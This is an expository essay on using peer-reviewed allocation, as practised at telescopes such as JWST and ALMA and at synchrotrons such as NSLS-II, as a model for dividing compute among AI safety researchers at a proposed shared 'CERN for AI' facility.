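# Peer-reviewed allocation of research facility time as a model for AI safety compute

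## The proposal and the argument for it

Most large public research facilities use peer-reviewed allocation to decide who may use their instruments. A research team writes a proposal that describes an experiment and the time it needs. Facility staff usually carry out a technical review to check that the instrument can do the work. In the peer review, other researchers in the same field then judge the proposal's merit, and the facility gives time to the proposals they rank highest. Facilities that use this method include telescopes, national supercomputers and synchrotrons, which are ring-shaped particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays for studying materials. All of them receive requests for more time than they have. Oversubscription is the time requested divided by the time available, so a telescope with 100 nights to give and requests for 400 has an oversubscription of four.

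AI safety researchers face a similar shortage, in their case of compute, the processing capacity used to train, run and experiment on AI models. Compute is usually measured in accelerator-hours, one accelerator-hour being one AI chip working for one hour. Supercomputer centres often count node-hours instead, where a node is a unit that holds several processors. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and alignment research is the part of it that tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Capability research aims to make models more able. The border between safety and capability research is blurry, so a figure such as Anthropic's estimate of its own safety compute depends on where one draws it.

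Several authors have proposed a joint institution, probably international, that would train the most capable ("frontier") models and have several research groups compete for its resources. Nobody has built such a facility. If somebody did, alignment researchers would need a share of its chips, and the rules that already govern how astronomers and X-ray scientists use shared facilities are an obvious place to look for ways to protect it.

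### What "CERN for AI" means

Most of these proposals carry the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states jointly pay for accelerators that none of them would build alone. According to GCSP, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first suggested the idea publicly at a summit in Geneva in 2017. The name has never had one meaning, and it remains unclear whether the institution should train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do fundamental research, and whether it should be a single site, a network or a funding scheme. The Future of Life Institute (2024) used the term for an international project that would bring frontier training runs together in one facility. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) calls for scientists to organise an institutional response to AI.

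Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has expressed some sympathy for the idea. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked him about a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He answered "I think so" and spoke of a long-held dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as human-level AI approached. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

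Two of the more detailed plans come from a Brussels think tank, the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG, later the Centre for Future Generations). The 2024 plan, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposed a European institution that would train its own frontier models, with trustworthy AI as its core mission. It would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, on at most five campuses. The project would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €13 billion for the superchips. The institution's leaders would divide the compute among three to ten work programmes.

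The follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), is more specific about the division. It would commit at least 25 percent of both compute and staff spending to "foundational" programmes, which cover interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), architectures with provable limits on their outputs, and reliable reasoning. The commitment is meant to keep resources from drifting toward quick wins and immediate applications. It doesn't quite set a minimum for safety research, because a team could spend much of the 25 percent on making models reason more reliably, which also makes them more capable.

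In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also proposes a project that trains frontier models, but one led by the United States, with its allies and the leading Western AI companies as partners. Belfield considers the programme that developed the F-35 fighter a better analogy than CERN, because frontier AI has military uses and CERN's physics has few. The project would order each new generation of chips in advance, build a cluster and train a model, repeating the cycle roughly every one to two years. It could then sell or transfer the older chips to licensed companies and agencies in the member states, so everyone else would get each generation later than the project. The plan includes risk assessment and testing before, during and after a training run, but as part of the run rather than as research that competes with it.

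In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, divides the work by time. He imagines a growing coalition of countries and companies that would first secure its chips and data centres, then pool its safety research, then scale AI well beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute the results. During the safety stage, the pooled compute would run automated safety researchers and AI systems that probe other AI systems for flaws. Outside scientists could study the internals of the most capable models through special interfaces or on site. When scaling begins, compute used for automated safety research could start to move to automated capability research, training and inference (running finished models). The steps would overlap in practice, but safety research would have the highest priority for compute early on and a lower priority during scaling,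 which Brundage regards as the most dangerous step.

Under other proposals, the institution would build no frontier models. In a chapter of *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Elliot Jones reports that some advocates want an institution that does only safety research. It would need its own data centres, but it would be unlikely to control the most capable models, so it would depend on companies for access to them and for knowledge of how they work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) separates a "Frontier AI Collaborative" from an "AI Safety Project" and raises doubts about whether the Project could secure enough model access and whether it would be worth drawing safety researchers away from the frontier companies. In such an institution, safety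 groups would compete for chips with one another rather than with training runs, so they would hardly need protection from stronger users.

### Why safety groups might lose out

Where the institution does train frontier models, safety experiments use the same chips as its other work, and training takes the largest share. Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train and use a large fraction of a company's computing power during that time. The chips in a training run must also exchange data at high speed, so the run needs a large, closely connected block of chips, and the institution cannot easily reassign part of that block while the run is under way.

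The ICFG plan's 400,000 chips would supply about 2.8 billion accelerator-hours a year at the 80 percent utilisation that Juijn and colleagues assume. A quarter of that is 700 million hours. If a single training run took every campus for three months, it would use only about a quarter of the year's hours, but nobody else could run anything until it finished. The facility could keep its promise of a yearly share while an alignment group waited three months to test a hypothesis about a model still in training.

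Some users might also pay for compute. Juijn and colleagues suggest that if the research came to nothing, Europe could recover most of its investment by renting the clusters to companies and academics. Petropoulos and colleagues include compute rental among the institution's ordinary sources of income. For models too dangerous to license, they would have the institution sell use of the model directly, which could bring in more than its programmes cost. These sales could create pressure to favour paying customers, since time spent on alignment experiments has no price attached. Governments could add to that pressure. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that countries with a say over programme funding might favour projects that benefit their own industries.

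Safety groups probably could not rely on leftover compute either. Juijn and colleagues expect that further progress in mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the patterns inside a model that produce its behaviour, will require large amounts of compute. The automated safety research that Brundage describes is designed to use a lot of compute. Companies have responded with promises, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give alignment research 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

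A shared facility might turn out better than this. Brundage argues that one project far ahead of its rivals could take its time and slow its capability work if safety lagged behind. That would free many chips, but it would not by itself give them to safety researchers. Brundage suggests using such a period for beneficial applications.

### User facility or single-mission laboratory

Peer review can help only if researchers apply for time, and not every laboratory takes applications. A user facility is a laboratory that opens its instruments to outside researchers, chosen by application. It serves many projects, most of which it does not direct. At a single-mission laboratory, managers set a goal, hire people to reach it and assign the equipment accordingly. The wartime Manhattan Project is the extreme example, since no outside group applied for a share of its uranium.

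Some plans for shared AI infrastructure closely resemble a user facility. The computer scientist Pierre Baldi wants shared compute for academic AI research on the scale of CERN's Large Hadron Collider or the James Webb Space Telescope, and argues that university clusters costing $10–100 million fall short by at least two orders of magnitude. *Compute for Good* proposes to pilot a "CERN for AI" on Europe's public supercomputers, and to give the European Union's AI Office a discretionary fund of compute for evaluating frontier systems. The project Belfield describes is much less like a user facility, since it is meant to carry out one training run after another.

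Petropoulos and colleagues propose a mix of external and in-house research. Some programmes would fund networks of partner institutions, with programme directors largely free to choose the recipients. In-house teams would do the sensitive work and long, concentrated jobs such as scaling up large models. Outsiders would have very limited access to the most sensitive programmes. A frontier facility would probably have a similar structure, with a core that runs its own programme and an outer part that hosts outside projects. Telescope-style rules could then govern only the outer part, and someone would first have to decide how many chips that part gets.

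CERN is hard to classify because it has features of both. In the mission statement that Petropoulos and colleagues quote, it describes its work as providing particle accelerators to researchers, which is what a user facility does. But its best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider, serves a few very large experiments that run for decades. A collaboration that wants to build one submits a letter of intent and later a full technical proposal. The LHC Experiments Committee, a group of physicists, reviews the plans and makes a recommendation to CERN's Research Board. The board, chaired by the director-general, makes the decision. The committee continues to monitor the experiment, but the collaboration does not return every year to compete for beam time. It has little need to, because the main detectors record collisions at the same time at different points around the ring, so approving one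 does not take a corresponding number of hours from the others.

Time on the smaller beam lines is shared more like time on a telescope. Separate committees, which report to the same Research Board, review proposals for the lower-energy accelerators and for ISOLDE, a CERN facility that produces short-lived atomic nuclei for many small teams. Teams at ISOLDE request a number of eight-hour shifts, and a shift given to one team is unavailable to the others.

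A frontier training run resembles a collider experiment in its size and in how long a single decision commits the machine. But sharing compute is more like sharing ISOLDE, because chips that are training a model cannot run someone else's interpretability experiment at the same time. Beam lines like ISOLDE's are therefore the better precedent for dividing compute, although the collider gives the phrase "CERN for AI" most of its appeal.

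### The argument in five premises

Suppose a shared frontier AI facility opens part of its compute to competing groups. The argument is that it should allocate this part by peer review of written proposals, as telescopes and synchrotrons do, and that alignment researchers would then keep access they might otherwise lose. The argument needs all five of its premises. Records from existing facilities provide direct evidence on whether peer review rations time well and whether it protects weaker users. How well it would work for frontier models has to be inferred from similar cases.

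1. Peer review rations scarce time acceptably. It need not be perfect. Panels have to pick good proposals often enough, at a cost in labour that applicants and reviewers will bear, and the teams that lose have to go on accepting the results.

2. The rules of peer-reviewed facilities protect weaker users from stronger ones. A ranking by merit does not do this on its own. Any protection has to come from the rules around the ranking, such as a reserved share, a fraction of the resource that only one class of user or purpose may receive.

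3. A facility can identify safety work, and can find competent and independent people to judge it. Without a workable definition, a capability team could relabel its project and take the protected hours. Without suitable judges, the facility could not tell a strong safety proposal from a weak one.

4. An award delivers what the researcher needs, including model access. Model access is permission to use a model, and it ranges from sending it prompts to inspecting or changing its weights, the internal parameters that training sets. An astronomer who wins a night gets the telescope along with it. An award of accelerator-hours includes chips, and not necessarily a model to run on them.

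5. Decisions come fast enough, and they are better than the decisions other methods would produce. A proposal round has to finish before the model in question is out of date. Peer review also has to beat its alternatives, among them lotteries, prices, programme directors and discretionary time, which a facility's director may grant outside the regular round.

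## How telescope committees divide observing time

At many telescopes, a committee of roughly four to ten astronomers reviews proposals. Once or twice a year, they mark the proposals, then meet to discuss and rank them (De Becker, 2026, *How to access astronomical observation facilities?*). De Becker estimates that 80 to 90 percent of proposals are good or very good and only a few percent are weak, so committees spend most of their effort choosing among projects that deserve time. Demand has ranged from 2 to 5 times the available time at the Very Large Telescope in Chile and from 6 to 12 times at the Hubble Space Telescope.

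In its fifth round of proposals (Cycle 5), the James Webb Space Telescope was oversubscribed by a factor of 12.5. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the selection, publishes its instructions to reviewers along with the results, so outsiders can follow the round in detail.

### One round of the Webb telescope

*JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) reports 2,930 submissions, more than any major observatory had ever received for one call. The Space Telescope Science Institute disqualified 75 of them for faults such as excess pages or text that identified the proposers, whose names reviewers are not supposed to know. Of the 2,855 valid proposals, 2,568 were ordinary requests for observing time. These asked for 99,782 hours, and the telescope had about 8,000 available. Most of the other valid proposals were for work on data already in the archive.

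Staff first sorted the proposals into eight scientific fields, moving 395 of them out of the field their authors had chosen because reviewers in another field knew the subject better. The size of a request then determined who would judge it. Very Small projects, which need at most 20 hours, went to external panels, one for each field, with 322 reviewers in all. These reviewers grade independently and never meet. The institute ranks the proposals by grade and recommends the top ones.

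Small projects (more than 20 and up to 50 hours) and Medium projects (up to 130) went to 18 discussion panels with 191 members. Before the meeting, a few members of the panel grade each proposal from 1 (best) to 5 on three criteria. *JWST Cycle 5 Discussion Panelist Orientation* (Peeples, Valenti and Levy, 2025) lists these as the project's impact within its subfield, its impact outside the subfield, and its suitability for Webb. The plain average determines the ranking, which favours projects with broad impact. A project that would transform a narrow specialism (1), matter little to anyone else (5) and be impossible on any other telescope (1) averages 2.3 and ranks behind a project graded 2 on every criterion.

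The institute averages the preliminary grades, and the panel discusses only the top 30 to 35 percent of proposals. A panelist may ask to bring back a lower-ranked proposal but needs a strong justification, and such proposals almost never win time. About two thirds of the proposals are therefore rejected on a few people's grades, without discussion. The panel does not see the preliminary grades of the proposals it discusses, so that the earlier ranking does not influence the discussion.

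The panels meet online for four days. Two reviewers lead the discussion of each proposal, and then every panelist without a conflict of interest grades it again. According to STScI's *Guidelines for Discussion Panel Chairs*, these grades are final once that discussion ends. The institute turns them into a ranked list, which the panel may reorder, for example if two projects would do nearly the same science or if one topic has taken most of the top places. Under STScI's *Final Ranking*, a proposal normally moves up only one place at a time, by a vote against the proposal directly above it, and panelists with a conflict over either proposal don't vote. The panelists then read statements of the teams' expertise for only the highly ranked proposals.

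According to STScI's *JWST Peer Review Guide*, the committee recommends proposals and the institute's director makes the final allocation. The director received the committee's list on March 5, 2026. Eight days later the institute announced 254 successful proposals, 8.9 percent of those submitted, with 8,009 hours of observing time.

Many observatories run the technical review alongside the scientific one. Webb's staff do it afterwards, and only for the recommended projects, which spares them from checking some 2,600 proposals that will get nothing. Peeples and colleagues told panelists to assume that a proposal was feasible and to ask if something was unclear. Leaving the technical review until last works partly because adjusting the observations can fix most technical problems at this stage.

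### How each field gets its hours

Each panel ranks only its own proposals, so the rankings do not determine how to divide hours between planets and distant galaxies. The institute makes a first division by proposal pressure, giving each discussion panel hours in proportion to the time its proposals request. The panel ranks its proposals carefully until they add up to twice this initial allocation, because some top-ranked proposals may be dropped as duplicates and more hours may become available later.

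In Cycle 5 the telescope could grant about 8 percent of the hours requested. At that ratio, a panel facing requests for 5,000 hours would get about 400 and would rank down to 800. Now suppose that astronomers in this field ask for 10,000 hours instead, while everyone else asks for the same as before. Total requests rise to 104,782 hours, the ratio falls to 7.6 percent, and the panel gets about 764 hours. The field has gained more than 360 hours, all of them from other fields, and its applicants' chances are only slightly lower than before. (The real calculation is more complicated, because the institute treats projects of different sizes separately.)

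A field's share therefore depends on how much its astronomers ask for, regardless of the quality of their proposals, since even a proposal that finishes last in its panel counts toward N. Reviewers grade whether a team has justified the hours it wants, which discourages padding. Submitting many proposals doesn't seem to help the sender either. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz note that the astronomers who submitted the most in Cycle 5 won nothing. But their requests would still have raised the allocations of the panels that received them.

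STScI uses this rule to keep success rates as even as possible across fields and types of proposal. It calls the allocations guidelines rather than entitlements, and it returns unused hours to a common pool, from which it gives panels extra time to even out success rates further. It is hard to name a better basis for the division. In *Telescope time without tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) argue that there is no rational way to decide whether a definitive study of quasars matters more than one of planets around other stars. They add that observatories tend to divide time in proportion to past applications or hours requested anyway.

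The astronomers' rule would give alignment researchers at a shared AI facility a little protection. If safety research had its own panel, capability researchers could not vote its hours away, because its share would depend on the hours requested. But if capability groups requested 19 accelerator-hours for every one that safety groups requested, safety research would start with 5 percent of the total, however urgent it was. Safety groups could request more, but a small field has few people to write proposals and run experiments. The rule is meant to give applicants equal chances, so a facility that considered safety research more important than its current size suggests would need a different one.

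### A separate route for large projects

Differences in project size cause a similar problem. Suppose a panel has 210 hours and its best proposal needs 150. Approving it means turning down four projects of about 35 hours each, and the panel might well prefer to satisfy four teams. If every panel did this, the telescope would rarely carry out long projects.

Two executive committees judge Webb's Large projects, those above 130 hours, with advice from the discussion panels. One committee covers our galaxy and everything in it, and the other covers everything beyond. Their members are the chairs and vice chairs of the discussion panels, who do not vote in their own panels. The committees also judge Treasury proposals of any size and the most ambitious archive projects.

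Discussion panels still rank Medium projects, but these have their own allocation, M, in addition to the general allocation, N. In one of STScI's worked examples, a panel has an N of 210 hours and an M of 160, and it ranks two Medium projects of 100 hours each second and fifth. The higher-ranked project takes 100 hours from M. The other takes the remaining 60 hours from M and 40 from N, which leaves enough of N for four Small projects, with a fifth on the borderline. In another example, the only Medium project ranks eighth, below the cutoff, so it gets no time even though M has 160 hours available. The panel cannot spend those hours on Small projects, because they return to the common pool. A panel therefore gains no time for Small projects by ranking Medium ones low.

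STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) gives the results by size:

| Size class | Hours per project | Main reviewers | Projects accepted | Hours awarded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Small | up to 20 | external panels | 105 | 1,116 | 1 in 9.6 |
| Small | over 20, up to 50 | discussion panels | 70 | 2,409 | 1 in 14.2 |
| Medium | over 50, up to 130 | discussion panels | 40 | 3,054 | 1 in 11.3 |
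| Large | over 130 | executive committees | 10 | 1,430 | 1 in 11.1 |

Large projects did about as well as Medium ones, and Small projects did worst. Ten Large projects received nearly 18 percent of the time. For Cycle 6, STScI expects to divide up to 7,700 hours among the size classes in proportion to demand. The separate route keeps large projects from competing directly with many small ones, but it doesn't guarantee them a fixed share of the year's time.

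An AI facility could borrow this part of the system fairly easily. An alignment team that wants to train several models from scratch to compare safety methods would need far more compute than a team that studies one finished model. If both proposals were ranked in a single list, the first team would face the same difficulty as the 150-hour telescope project.

### Applicants as reviewers

Cycle 5 needed about 550 reviewers, many of whom were also applicants. STScI reports that 10 percent of panelists' proposals succeeded, compared with 9 percent of all proposals. Of the 28 proposals that panelists sent to their own panels, seven won time, when two or three would be expected at the overall rate. The sample is small, and panelists sit out discussions in which they have a conflict, so this is not enough to conclude that panels favour their members.

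Some observatories require every applicant to review other applicants' proposals, a system known as distributed peer review. Merrifield and Saari, an astronomer and a mathematician, designed it after the European Southern Observatory (ESO) gave Merrifield three weeks to assess 113 proposals. At 20 minutes per proposal, that is a full working week on top of a normal job. They also feared that overworked committees would make more random decisions, and that applicants would respond by submitting more proposals to improve their odds, adding to the committees' workload.

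In their design, anyone who submits a proposal must rank m rival proposals from the same subfield or drop out of the competition. Someone who submits two proposals has to review twice as many, so reviewing capacity grows with demand and each extra chance of winning time requires more reviewing. The observatory then combines these rankings into one with a modified Borda count, a voting method in which a proposal gets m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero for a last place.

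An applicant could use this power to push down strong rivals. To discourage that, the observatory compares each reviewer's list with the combined ranking and computes a score:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{1}{\lfloor m^2/2 \rfloor}\sum_{j}\left|r_j - g_j\right|$$

Here $r_j$ is the place the reviewer gave to proposal j, and $g_j$ is its place among the same m proposals in the combined ranking. With four proposals the divisor is 8. A reviewer whose list matches the combined order scores 1, one who swaps the top two scores 0.75, and one who reverses the whole order scores 0. A reviewer's own proposals move up a few places if the score is high and down if it is low. The adjustment affects only the middle of the list, where the choice is fairly arbitrary anyway.

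Merrifield and Saari tested the design in a simulated round with 100 applicants who could not tell apart proposals within ten places of each other. With eight proposals per reviewer, the errors in the final ranking were about as large as this uncertainty. They then made 10 percent of the reviewers rank at random and 5 percent deliberately reverse their lists, and the reviewers' scores separated these groups from the competent majority fairly well. They suggested moving reviewers with scores above 0.6 up the final ranking and those below 0.3 down, by as many as ten places.

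However, the simulated cheats were rather crude. Suppose a reviewer puts the best of eight proposals last but ranks the other seven in the same order as the community. The best proposal is seven places off and each of the others is one place off, so the sum is 14, the divisor is 32 and the score is 0.56. With the suggested thresholds, the reviewer loses the bonus but gets no penalty. The incentive therefore works much better against general sabotage than against a reviewer who marks down a single rival.

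To earn the bonus, reviewers have to rank the proposals as they think the community would, whatever they prefer themselves. Merrifield and Saari name "conservative mediocrity" as perhaps the greatest potential concern, since a reviewer who favors a speculative proposal risks disagreeing with everyone else. They propose telling all applicants to support exciting speculative work, so that each expects the others to support it too. That might help in an established science. In a young field such as alignment research, where there is less consensus to predict, the bonus could easily go to reviewers who guess which approach is in fashion.

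### Trials at two observatories

Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues tried the method at ESO in 2018 and described the trial in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). They recruited 172 applicants, each with one proposal, and gave each of them eight others to grade. The results had no effect on who got time, because ESO's regular committee reviewed the same proposals as usual. They imitated the committee's way of assigning proposals for 60 volunteers, and for the other 112 they used software that compared the text of the proposals with the reviewers' published papers. All but five volunteers finished on time.

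The study measured consistency by repeatedly drawing two groups of three reviewers for each proposal and comparing the resulting rankings. About 40 percent of the proposals in one group's top quarter were also in the other's, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Members of ESO's panels agree about as often when they grade at home before their meeting, so the applicants who served as reviewers were no less consistent than hand-picked panelists. Any concern that this level of agreement is too low therefore applies to peer review in general.

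The comparison with the committee's final ranking gave quite different results. Only 26 percent of the proposals in the volunteers' top quarter were also in the committee's top quarter after its meeting, close to the 25 percent expected by chance. The two rankings agreed somewhat better on the worst proposals. Much of the gap probably comes from the meeting itself, since only 64 percent of the proposals in the committee's top quarter before that round's meeting were still there afterwards. Discussion may have corrected misunderstandings, or the most forceful panelists may have got their way. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows the true merit of the proposals, and only 136 of them were left for this comparison.

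The volunteers liked the experience on the whole. In the survey, 62 considered the comments on their proposals better than the committee's usual ones, 66 found them similar and 18 found them worse. But 91 said they had struggled with proposals outside their expertise or might have been unfair to them, while 56 reported little or no such difficulty.

ALMA, a large array of radio antennas in Chile, was the first to use distributed peer review on a large scale to allocate real observing time. Its panels had become hard to sustain, with 158 reviewers who typically read 75 proposals each. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 round, in which 1,016 reviewers judged 1,497 proposals. Projects that asked for 25 hours or more on the main array still went to panels. For each proposal it submitted, a team had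 to name one member to rank ten others and comment on each. Reviewers without a doctorate needed a mentor. In an optional second stage, reviewers could read one another's anonymous comments and revise their own rankings, but they made changes in only 15 percent of cases. A team that failed to submit its reviews risked having its proposal cancelled, and ALMA had to reject only one proposal for this reason.

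Reviewers disagreed a great deal about the same proposal, with a typical spread (standard deviation) of 2.6 places across its ten ranks. Random ranking would give 2.9, and perfect judgement would still give 1.1, because each reviewer sees a different set of ten. Panelists in the previous round disagreed only slightly less before they met. When Donovan Meyer and colleagues converted the panel scores into ranks, the spread was 2.4 before the meetings and 2.0 afterwards. Some of that drop is expected, because panelists who have heard one another's opinions no longer judge independently.

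ALMA left out Merrifield and Saari's bonus for matching the consensus because it could penalise honest differences of opinion. ESO's trial didn't raise or lower anyone's proposal based on their reviews either, so neither is evidence that the bonus works. ALMA may not need it. Each reviewer ranks only ten of nearly 1,500 proposals, and each of those proposals is ranked by ten reviewers, so ranking a rival unfairly low barely improves the reviewer's own chances. If 20 alignment teams competed for a few large awards at a shared AI facility, each would review a good part of the competition. Ranking rivals unfairly low would help a team much more there, and the teams would probably recognise one another's work.

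### What astronomers complain about

ALMA's applicants rated 73 percent of comments as helpful and 24 percent as inaccurate or unhelpful. They were more likely to rate a comment as helpful if it came with a good rank, so the ratings partly measure how pleased they were with their ranks. In written remarks, they complained most about poor comments, and many objected to the wide spread of their ranks. The best panel reports had been better than the best of these comments, but applicants had more often found panel reports useless for improving a proposal.

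Some astronomers were still frustrated with distributed review three years later. In Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024), the astronomer Meredith MacGregor says she has yet to meet anyone who thinks it is great, and adds, "It seems chaotic." Astronomers told the magazine that reviewers never discuss the proposals, that graduate students may be judging them, that unusual projects may not reach anyone who understands them, and that a reviewer may want time on the same instrument.

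Nando Patat, who runs proposal selection at ESO and helped conduct the experiment there, replies that the method gives each proposal more readers, matches readers better to the subject and gives each of them less to read. He cites surveys in which applicants say they are satisfied. On the students, he says that junior scientists, if anything, give better feedback than senior ones. The trials only partly support that claim. At ALMA, applicants rated comments from junior reviewers about as helpful as those from senior ones, but in Patat's own experiment graduate students hardly ever wrote comments that applicants found very helpful.

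The data also give some support to the worry about unusual projects. Donovan Meyer and colleagues found that reviewers who said they knew little or nothing about a proposal's subject tended to rank it below average. About 12 percent of assignments went to such reviewers, even though the software had matched nearly all assignments to reviewers' stated expertise. ALMA has since added machine learning to its matching.

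John Carpenter, who introduced the system at ALMA, concedes that reviewers sometimes misread a proposal and that in a panel discussion somebody can correct them. He told Physics Today that ALMA reviewers now revise their assessments in only about 8 percent of cases after seeing what others wrote, so this second stage is a weak substitute for discussion.

The observatories now combine distributed review with panels. ALMA uses distributed review for nearly everything except the 40 or so largest requests a year, and ESO uses it for about half of its proposals, which leaves its panels more time to discuss the rest. Webb has mostly kept its panels, although Christine Chen, who leads its science policy group, says recruiting 600 reviewers for one round was hard. She wants to know each reviewer's expertise and to keep people who dominate or harass others out of the discussions. For requests of up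 to 20 hours, Webb's external panels work much like distributed review, except that the institute chooses the reviewers.

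## How synchrotrons allocate beam time

A synchrotron sends electrons around a ring at nearly the speed of light. When magnets bend their path, the electrons emit light ranging from infrared to X-rays. Beamlines at many points around the ring carry this light to instruments. The National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II) on Long Island, New York, has 29 beamlines on a half-mile ring. They can all run at the same time, so a chemist can study a battery on one beamline without taking time from a biologist who is studying a protein on another.

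Each beamline specialises in certain techniques, and time on the wrong one is useless. Synchrotrons therefore rank proposals separately for each beamline, and demand varies widely between them. In the first cycle of 2026, the Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, granted 94 percent of the time requested on one infrared beamline and 23 percent on its most crowded beamline. ALS scores proposals from 1 (best) to 5. A proposal with a score of 2.0 would have won time on the infrared beamline, where the cutoff was 2.32, but not on the crowded one, where it was 1.74. At MAX IV, a Swedish synchrotron, oversubscription measured in proposals rather than hours ranged from 1.07 to 5.00 across beamlines in the autumn 2026 round.

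Across all its beamlines, ALS granted 51 percent of the time requested, compared with about 8 percent at the Webb telescope. ALS's share was much the same in 2008, when its *General User Proposal Scores* listed requests for 7,152 eight-hour shifts and awards of 3,583. A panel that can satisfy half the demand mostly has to reject weaker proposals, which is probably easier than choosing among excellent ones, as ESO's trial also suggested. Synchrotrons are therefore only weak evidence that peer review would work at an AI facility where demand for chips was many times the supply.

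### One proposal at NSLS-II

NSLS-II runs three four-month cycles a year. For the January to April 2027 cycle, it set a proposal deadline of September 30, 2026 and scheduled its panel meetings for October 22. A team may request up to three beamlines in one proposal.

Beamline staff first check whether the experiment is technically feasible, a step that Webb's staff leave until last. Feasible proposals then go to a panel of outside scientists who know the technique. According to NSLS-II's *Proposal Evaluation*, the importance of the research counts for 45 percent of the score and the quality of the experimental plan for 40 percent. The other 15 percent is for indirect benefits to society, such as education or work with communities that are new to synchrotrons.

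The panel also recommends how many shifts the team should get in the coming cycle and the maximum over the proposal's lifetime, for example four now and 12 in total. NSLS-II's *Beam Time Proposal News* (2019) introduced a procedure for teams that request two beamlines, in which each beamline's panel gives its own score and number of shifts. A team may therefore get time on one beamline but not the other.

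NSLS-II's *Beam Time Allocation* describes the last step, in which the facility goes down each beamline's list of requests in score order. The list includes both new proposals and new requests on older proposals that are still valid. Management approves the result, and the beamline's lead scientist draws up the schedule. Because the facility largely chose between fields when it decided which beamlines to build, nobody has to divide hours between batteries and proteins the way Webb's institute has to divide them between planets and galaxies.

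Other American synchrotrons follow roughly the same steps but differ in how they score. ALS sends each proposal to four external reviewers and two panel members, and the panel then approves a final score. In 2023, the Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource (SSRL) began having panel members do the reviews themselves. SSRL gives no time to proposals with the worst possible rating, even if time is available. It also flags multiple proposals from one team and may combine or reject them, which makes it harder for a large group to improve its odds by splitting its work into several proposals.

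The Advanced Photon Source (APS) near Chicago also grades how much a project needs the facility. APS's *Review Criteria for General User Proposals* gives the best grade to work that depends on the facility's unique features and the worst to work that makes no use of them. A shared AI facility should probably copy this, because an alignment experiment that works just as well on a small, openly available model doesn't need chips next to a frontier model.

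### Close calls at the cutoff

When several proposals have nearly the same score at the cutoff for beam time, the allocation panel at NSLS-II may consider whether an applicant is a new user, whether returning users have been well prepared and productive, and whether they have published work from earlier visits. Suppose a newcomer, a group with five papers from past visits and a group with none all want the last six shifts. The group with no papers is clearly at a disadvantage, but the panel has to use its judgement to choose between the other two, because the published rule doesn't rank being new against having a productive record.

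ALS leaves less to judgement. It breaks ties at the cutoff with a small lottery, putting the tied proposals in random order and giving out time from the top. If a proposal gets no time, ALS also improves its score by 0.2 for later cycles, until it wins time and the score reverts. Lower scores are better, so with a cutoff of 1.42, a proposal scoring 1.6 would fail and return with 1.4, which would be enough if the cutoff stayed the same. Because all unsuccessful proposals get this bonus, it helps them only against new ones. According to APS's *Concepts, Definitions, and Help*, a proposal there can receive the bonus twice, for a total of 0.4, and applicants can appeal a score.

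SSRL considers a team's record in more than close decisions. When a team asks for more time on an existing proposal, the facility considers how efficiently and productively the team used its earlier time, and the review panel may change the rating.

New alignment groups would benefit from a preference for newcomers only if their proposals already scored close to the cutoff. A preference for productive groups could easily hurt them, because in a queue shared with capability teams, the teams that had received the most compute would usually have the most results to show.

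### Classes of access

The general queue isn't the only way to get beam time. NSLS-II's *User Access Policy*, which was still in force in July 2026, divides the time available to users on each beamline as follows:

| Class | Purpose | Who decides | Share of user time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user | One team's experiments | Outside panels | At least 50 percent, together with the next two classes |
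| Block allocation group | Short requests from several groups in one proposal | Outside panels | Part of the same 50 percent |
| Rapid access | Work that can't wait for the next round | Outside panels | Part of the same 50 percent |
| Partner user | Longer-term access for groups that contribute to the facility | Management, advised by outside panels | Up to 35 percent |
| Discretionary | Typically experiments by beamline staff | Beamline management | Up to 15 percent |
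| Proprietary | Confidential work by paying users | The director | No share of its own |

The two upper limits add up to 50 percent, so the ordinary classes keep their half as long as the facility respects the limits. These percentages apply only to user time. Before each cycle, NSLS-II's management, in consultation with beamline staff, reserves time on each beamline for maintenance, upgrades and commissioning (getting new equipment to work). If this took 90 of a beamline's 300 shifts, users would have 210 and the ordinary classes could count on 105, or 35 percent of the total. The guarantee also starts only once a beamline is mature, typically about a year after it first receives light. At a shared AI facility, a similar rule might guarantee outside researchers half of whatever time the training runs left over, which could be very little.

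Partner users get reliable time in return for contributions such as equipment, software or staff. NSLS-II's Partner User Agreements typically last up to three years, and renewal depends partly on past performance. At ALS, partner teams help to fund, build and run beamlines, and they must set aside a negotiated part of the time for general users. Unless their agreement says otherwise, team members can't add to their guaranteed share by applying for general time on their own beamline.

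The ALS policy explicitly balances the need of researchers with little money for assured access against the need of groups that invest heavily for a fair return. At a shared AI facility, a company that supplied chips would be a natural partner, while most safety groups would have little to offer in exchange. The synchrotron rules useful to those groups are the cap on partners' time and the ban on claiming time twice. The cap can be fairly loose, since partners at SSRL may generally have up to half of a beamline's time.

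Block allocation groups let several research groups pool short requests and move the time between projects and samples as needed. NSLS-II first offered them on its structural biology beamlines and extended them to three other beamlines in 2019 because they had worked well. Another synchrotron, APS, lists block allocation groups in its *Proposal Types and Templates* but marks them as unavailable.

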